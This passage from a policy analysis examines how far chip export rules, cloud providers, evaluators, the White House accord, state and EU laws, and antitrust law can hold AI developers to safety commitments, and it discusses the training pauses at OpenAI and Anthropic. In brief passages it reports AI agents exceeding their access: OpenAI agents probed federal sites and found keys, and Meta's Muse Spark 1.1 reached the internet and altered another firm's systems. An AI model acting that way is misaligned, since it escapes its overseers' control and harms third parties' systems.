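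The rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. A data centre already doing so must get a licence within 90 days to continue, or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. Qualifying American companies are exempt from this requirement.

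"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running continuously, that many chips could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about four months, but they would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The eight-chip server that could run a stolen or downloaded model is about 1 percent of the limit.

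Linked data centres count as one, so an operator can't avoid the rule by dividing a customer's chips among its buildings. A developer might still rent smaller amounts of compute from unconnected companies and train over the internet, although the largest such runs have so far been well behind commercial ones.

Early reports suggest that losing rented chips would delay new models. Moonshot, which published Kimi K3.1 Pro, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas data centres. The Business Times reported this in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources. If Moonshot now releases a major model every six months, switching to one a year would add three months to its average lag behind the best closed model, assuming each release still came equally close to that model.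 The lag for open-weight models as a whole would grow less, because other developers would publish in the meantime.

Chinese-made chips cannot yet fill the gap. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. If every Chinese developer had only 7 percent of its American competitors' compute, and compute on both sides grew 4.5-fold a year, the formula would give a delay of about ten months. The measured lags are shorter, so rented chips and distillation have probably made up some of the difference.

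These rules slow open-weight developers in China, but they are a poor way to enforce a safety standard because access to chips depends on where a developer has its headquarters. A certificate issuer could expect browser makers to accept it if it followed their rules, but a Chinese developer that adopts strict safety tests gains no right to American chips. An American developer can buy as many as it can afford even if it skips every test. The US government could make safety a condition of its licences, but a developer that had already moved to Huawei's chips would have little reason to meet it.

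### Why chip and cloud companies might not enforce a standard

The rules show that governments can make private companies control who uses advanced chips. A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 requires the final buyer of certain exported chips to check its customers and keep unauthorised ones from using the chips remotely. Licence applicants must list remote users with links to China, Russia and six other places, and an independent laboratory must test each shipment before it leaves the United States.

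A cloud company could use a similar system for safety by asking any customer that wanted more than, say, 10,000 chips for a month to show a current audit from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The company already knows who the customer is and how many chips the customer is using, so it would not have to inspect the model. Anthropic rents a large part of its compute from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI has long relied on Microsoft, so losing a supplier would be a serious penalty for either.

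Chip makers have less control, because a chip keeps working after it is sold. They could refuse to sell more chips to a company that broke the rules, which would matter a great deal to a developer that needed new ones every year. Nvidia's refusal would be the most effective, because it is the main supplier to companies that do not design their own chips.

Cloud companies and Nvidia don't have much reason to be the first to restrict access. Browser makers gave up little income when they rejected a careless certificate issuer, but a cloud company that turned away the customer in the earlier example would lose about $140 million, and another provider would probably take the contract. Nvidia also profits from open-weight models and has publicly opposed early restrictions on them.

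Some cloud providers also have a commercial interest in which AI developers succeed. Google and Amazon have invested in Anthropic, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Google trains competing models. A developer that Google refused to serve could reasonably suspect that Google was protecting its own products. Companies with their own data centres, such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, don't need a cloud provider's permission to train models.

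Premise 5 therefore passes this test for now, though it is weaker than it looked. Compute can be used to penalize developers, including open-weight developers that need large training runs, and nothing in the Linux world could do that. Suppliers have not yet used it to enforce a safety standard, and they probably won't unless a government binds all of them at once. Even then, they could delay only new models, not ones people had already downloaded.

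### Who can examine a model

Control over access also determines how much outsiders can learn about a model. Evaluators can download an open-weight model and test it themselves, but they need the company's permission to test a closed model in depth. An ordinary account comes with the company's filters and refusals, so a low score on a dangerous task may mean only that the model refused to answer.

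Companies have given outside evaluators quite different levels of access. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an older Anthropic model, inferred that the UK's AI Security Institute had only shallow access to it. Google DeepMind had let outside groups turn its safety filters down or off. The post reasonably argued that users have more time than evaluators and will learn better ways around refusals, so a shallow test can miss abilities that users later find.

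METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the deepest recent examination of an AI company, looked beyond Anthropic's models to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic gave the nonprofit extensive access for this work. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to say when its findings depended on the removed evidence, and it published a table showing what it could and could not discuss.

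Readers of that assessment know that the gaps exist, but they have to trust METR's judgment of what was in them. Competition helps explain the gaps, because a company risks more by publishing its methods when rivals follow one another closely. A competitor that releases free open-weight models adds to that risk, because it can use a published method immediately and share the result with everyone.

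Anthropic plans to go further by placing evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how well people oversee its AI agents. If the arrangement works, the evaluators will learn some things that nobody could learn by downloading a model, such as what stronger models the developer is keeping back and whether anyone is watching the agents it uses internally.

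A standard therefore needs different checks for open and closed developers. Anyone can keep testing a published model, but outsiders can check a closed developer only while it chooses to cooperate or a contract or law requires it to. A closed developer that wanted to weaken its duties quietly could start by limiting what evaluators may see.

### What a developer can take back

After releasing a closed model, a developer can still block requests, close accounts or withdraw the model, but it can't do any of this once people have downloaded the weights. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued that whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developer adds and how it tests them. This is much truer of closed models than of open-weight models, whose users can remove the safeguards.

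Even with a closed model, a company can act only on misuse it notices, and it cannot recall advice the model has already given or answers a rival has already used for training.

The United States briefly tried to control weights directly. In January 2025, BIS introduced export controls on the weights of certain closed models, JD Supra reported. That May it announced that it would not enforce the wider rule they belonged to, and in November 2026 it formally removed the weight controls, according to Morrison Foerster. The controls might have kept a company from sending its most capable model to the wrong customer, but they would not have restricted access to a model that its developer had already put on the internet.

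Companies that host open-weight models can add filters, watch for misuse and stop offering a model that proves dangerous, though they have less control than a closed developer. These measures affect many users of very large models, because few own a server that can run one. But anyone who can rent eight chips can run a downloaded copy without the filters, and a provider that rents out bare machines may never know which model is on them.

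## What laws, audits and public commitments add

Chip and cloud companies have not used their power over developers to enforce a safety standard, so any pressure to stay in one has to come from elsewhere. A developer that leaves might break a law, lose staff and customers who care about safety, or annoy a government it depends on. Premise 5, that nothing else holds members to the standard, is true only if these consequences are too minor to keep developers from leaving.

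### A promise made at the White House

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. The accord has four layers, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

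1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how it behaves, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems unintentionally.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside makes its own assessment of the controls.
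4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone in the first three layers.

The accord had no dates at first. On 3 December the White House published a timetable, which Stan set out.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a schedule for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
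| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

Anyone will be able to see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year, but it will be harder to tell whether the audit means much. Stan noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the January standards are internal, so each company could write its own. AI auditors don't yet have rules written by outsiders to check a company against, as financial auditors do, although the six companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

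The accord created no legal duties. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. When he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse, he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that mislead consumers.

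Leaving would still carry some political risk. These companies want government contracts, export licences and friendly regulation, and a chief executive who had signed beside the president would have to explain the change of mind. But that pressure depends on what the president wants, and Trump opposes federal AI legislation. He also obtained the companies' promise informally and could release them from it the same way.

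Several signatories publish open weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss, Google has Gemma and Nvidia has Nemotron. Meta planned in August to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. The accord therefore covers some open-weight developers, though its controls on models in use can't extend to downloaded copies. None of the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models signed. Microsoft and Amazon, whose clouds could help enforce a standard, didn't sign either.

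### Laws that enforce a company's own rules

Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* reports that the European Union, California and New York regulate frontier AI development, while the US federal government does not. Illinois has since joined them.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Are open-weight models covered? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their revenue exceeds $500 million a year | Yes | $1 million per violation |
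| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Yes | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, with fines available since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic risk" | Yes, with an exemption from some paperwork for less powerful models | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

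California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's law allows only 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Both laws protect whistleblowers. SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, because it counts letting others copy or modify a model as deployment.

But SB 53 leaves most of the framework's content to the company. A developer must describe how it sets thresholds and decides on safeguards, and the law does not specify where the thresholds should be. The developer can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change. The state can fine a company that secretly releases a dangerous model it promised to hold back, but the release may be legal if the company first deletes the promise and gives its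 reasons.

SB 53 is therefore fairly good at catching companies that secretly break their commitments, but poor at stopping them from openly weakening those commitments. When Anthropic dropped its general promise about risk in February 2026, it announced the change and explained it, which is all the law requires of a company changing its framework.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo independent audits every year, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The other two states have no such requirement. Hiring an auditor under the White House accord is voluntary, but a company subject to the Illinois law will need one whatever happens to the accord.

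### How Europe treats open models

The EU AI Act goes further than the American laws because it sets duties that a company cannot remove by rewriting its own policy. The provider of a model with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. The Commission can fine the provider, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal.

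A developer that releases a model under a genuinely free licence, with its weights and basic technical information, is exempt from some documentation duties. It still has to publish a copyright policy and a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the same basic legal duties as developers of closed ones.

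The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a recognised way to show that they comply. It is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance by other means. Early signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. No leading Chinese developer was on the first list of signatories in August 2025.

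The code calls for providers to build safeguards that withstand attacks such as harmful retraining, taking into account how they release the model. This is much harder for an open-weight developer, because users can retrain its model without supervision.

Another provision of the code reduces closed developers' duties as open models improve. A signatory normally has to protect its model's weights from theft, but not if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is reasonable, since a thief could download something better. But it means that a signatory could release a model in January with full protection for its weights, then lawfully drop that protection in June, after a stronger open-weight model appeared, without breaking or leaving the code.

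### Who falls below the thresholds

The American revenue threshold of $500 million fits open-weight developers badly, because a company that gives away its model may take many customers from closed developers while earning little itself. Suppose a free model replaces $1 billion of closed models' sales, but its developer earns only $100 million from hosting and support. The developer would fall well below the threshold despite displacing twice that amount in sales. In California, it would still have some reporting duties if it had used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model, but it would not need a safety framework, and the law's fines apply only to large developers.

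Compute thresholds can miss open-weight models too. DeepSeek-V3 was one of the leading open-weight models when it came out, but it was below both California's threshold and the EU's.

Enforcement also depends on where a company has assets or wants to sell. California can sue a Chinese company that offers a model to Californians, but it could have difficulty collecting a fine if the company has no American staff or assets. The EU has a stronger position with companies that want to sell there. Withdrawing a model from the European market would stop legitimate hosts from offering it, but existing copies would still work.

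### What the fines are worth

Suppose a company with revenue of $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, is considering whether to skip six weeks of safety work. It expects the work to cost it 5 percent of its sales during that time, or $210 million. If the company promised the work in its California framework, skipping it could bring a fine of up to $1 million, which is about 15 minutes of revenue. Under European law, a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be $1.1 billion.

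On money alone, the California fine would change the decision only if regulators found about 200 separate violations. The European fine would change it if the company saw more than about a one-in-five chance of paying the maximum. Regulators rarely start with the maximum, so the fine is a weaker deterrent than that calculation suggests. But an order to stop selling the model in Europe could cost the company more than any fine.

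Public documents also expose companies to risks outside these laws. A state attorney general may not collect much for a broken promise, but a finding that the company broke it could help customers or investors who sue. Anthropic became a listed company on 19 November 2026, so a misleading account of its safeguards could now lead to claims from shareholders. Duball reported that the company's prospectus had warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

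OpenAI faces such a claim over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action allege that the company violated California's computer intrusion law and that its models' autonomy does not excuse it from responsibility. A loss could make careless testing far more expensive than any fine under SB 53. A similar case against an open-weight developer would be harder to bring if a stranger had modified the model and run it elsewhere, because the court would have to decide how much of the harm came from the developer's choices.

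### A review that leaves out open weights

In June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a pre-release review of advanced models. Participation is voluntary, and developers would give the government access for up to thirty days (De Mooy, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI*, 2026). The law firm Venable noted in *New EO on AI, Innovation, and Security* (2026) that the order creates no permit requirement, but it expected companies to follow the process anyway and thought it might become a market expectation.

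The White House finished the framework by its August deadline but kept the contents private and declined to say when companies would begin using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes the exemption as covering models made by American companies, while *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) understands it to cover Chinese ones too. The extent of the exemption is uncertain until the government publishes the text.

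MacCarthy attributed the exclusion partly to the campaign against restrictions on open models, led by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new industry group. Campaigners argued that open models support competition and let businesses adapt AI to specialised work. A thirty-day wait would also be harder on a start-up with one product than on Google.

Two practical objections to including open models are stronger. Users can sometimes remove a model's safeguards within minutes, so reviewing the original may reveal little about the version a criminal will use. Banning a model that failed the review might also do no good. The AI reporter Tony Peng argued that weights spread around the world in minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers.

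Reviewers can address the first objection by removing the safeguards before testing, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and measuring what the altered model can do. Review before release is also more useful for open-weight models than for closed ones, because it is the last chance to prevent publication.

MacCarthy answered the second objection by comparing it to the claim that gun laws leave only outlaws with guns. Most people download large models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers, and many of the companies providing these services are subject to American law. A ban would deter ordinary businesses from using a dangerous model about as much as bans on other illegal goods do. This argument is convincing for commercial use but much less so for biological attack, where a few people willing to use an illegal copy could cause the harm. MacCarthy accepted that foreign hosts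 were the real difficulty and wanted the United States to seek China's cooperation, using access to the American market as leverage.

He also gave an example that makes the exclusion hard to defend. During a security test, a testing company's mistake let Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet, and it altered another firm's systems. Under the reported rule, Muse Spark 1.2 would be exempt from the review because Meta planned to publish its weights, although publishing a model's weights does not make it less likely to behave that way.

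### How use can move while everyone complies

Suppose the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by 120 days. If every closed developer submits to a 30-day review that delays its releases by the full 30 days, and open-weight developers carry on as before, the gap customers see will shrink by a quarter, to 90 days, without anyone breaking a rule or training a better open model.

Some customers would then find the free model recent enough and switch to it, so more of the country's AI use would depend on models the government had never examined.

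The effect would be smaller if companies ran the government's tests alongside their own, since the review might then add only a few days. It would also be smaller for work that needs the best model. But the exemption gives companies that can afford to publish weights an extra reason to do so. Anthropic would lose far more by giving away its best model than by waiting a month. For an advertising company such as Meta, the difference could be smaller.

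### Whether restraint has weakened

News reports in November 2026 described both OpenAI and Anthropic as holding back training, but the two companies had made different kinds of decision. OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, and EconoTimes, citing it, reported that the company "had paused" training and evaluation of its most capable models. That phrase most likely refers to two earlier pauses.

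The first followed the Hugging Face break-in. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In its announcement, OpenAI gave a second reason, early evidence that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for hacking.

In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Its agents had behaved unexpectedly while collecting information from federal websites. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* relayed that the agents had found keys giving access to data at the Department of Education, though they collected only public information. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in extra safeguards,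 and that it expected to need more pauses.

Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. It kept selling its existing models and moved more than 100 technical employees to work that included alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend. It also introduced a 14-day wait before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*.

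Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That makes it better evidence of voluntary restraint than OpenAI's pauses, which came after its agents had publicly embarrassed it. The six-week delay was also a substantial concession, because 42 days is nearly half of the 93-day lag that Raschka measured for open-weight models at the start of December. If the delay pushes the release back by the full six weeks, and no other closed developer releases a comparable model first, the next open-weight model could arrive only about 51 days behind.

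These decisions came while open models were improving quickly, and there is no sign that either company became less willing to stop.

However, three decisions at two companies can't establish a trend, and both companies had money to spare. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock market listing less than two weeks before it announced the delay, so any pressure on its safety budget from free rivals would barely have shown by then. Three years of falling prices would be a much better test.

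Amodei has a more optimistic explanation for why companies hold back. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a company that adopts a good practice attracts better staff, and its competitors copy the practice to keep up. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice.

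This is a chief executive's account of his own company, and he acknowledged that commercial competition also pushes in the opposite direction. The mechanism is believable while skilled researchers are scarce and many of them care about safety. It would do less to restrain a developer whose staff cared more about open release. Still, DeepSeek published a policy on dangerous models in December although no American law required it to, so concern about safety has spread beyond the companies that sell closed models.

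### Why companies cannot simply agree to wait

A developer that delays a product alone risks losing customers to competitors that don't. Agreeing to delay together would remove much of that risk, but competitors who agree to hold back a product may be breaking antitrust law.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

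The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The subscribers therefore have to show that the companies made an agreement. Similar public statements are weak evidence of one, because each company could want a slower pace for its own reasons. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone was not enough even for such a case to proceed.

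A real agreement would carry more antitrust risk, even with a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. AI companies that agreed to delay their models for six weeks would have to explain why their argument was different.

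| Joint action | Likely antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Developing common tests for dangerous abilities | Low, if outsiders can take part and members remain free to compete |
| Sharing reports of safety incidents | Low, if the reports leave out prices and release plans |
| Agreeing not to supply a developer that fails an audit | Higher, because it may be an illegal boycott |
| Agreeing when to train or release models | High, because it directly limits what customers can buy |

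The legally safest joint actions are also the ones that restrain members least. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could probably publish tests and certify auditors without much trouble, but punishing a member that ignored them would carry more legal risk. Its founders modeled it on FINRA, which has considerable protection from antitrust claims because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it and approves its rules. The AI companies plan to operate without government oversight, so they would not have that protection.

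The White House accord does not solve this problem. Officials can encourage companies to meet, but the Supreme Court has held since a 1940 case about oil companies that informal government approval does not make an illegal agreement legal. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption for AI companies, though they welcomed guidance from regulators.

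A law requiring every developer to wait would avoid the difficulty, because obeying it would not be an agreement between competitors. Both companies have asked for something like this. Amodei wants the government to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds unless safety has improved to match. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing the later, reinforcement-learning stage of any frontier training run. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for security requirements on businesses that host and run AI models, which would reach many users of open-weight models developed abroad.

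Premise 5 is therefore wrong about some duties and close to right about others. A large developer in California can't secretly abandon its published framework without breaking the law, and in Europe it can't escape its main duties by rewriting its framework. But the hardest promise to keep is to hold back a model while competitors go ahead, and American law mostly leaves that decision to each company. Antitrust law also makes it risky for companies to agree to hold back.
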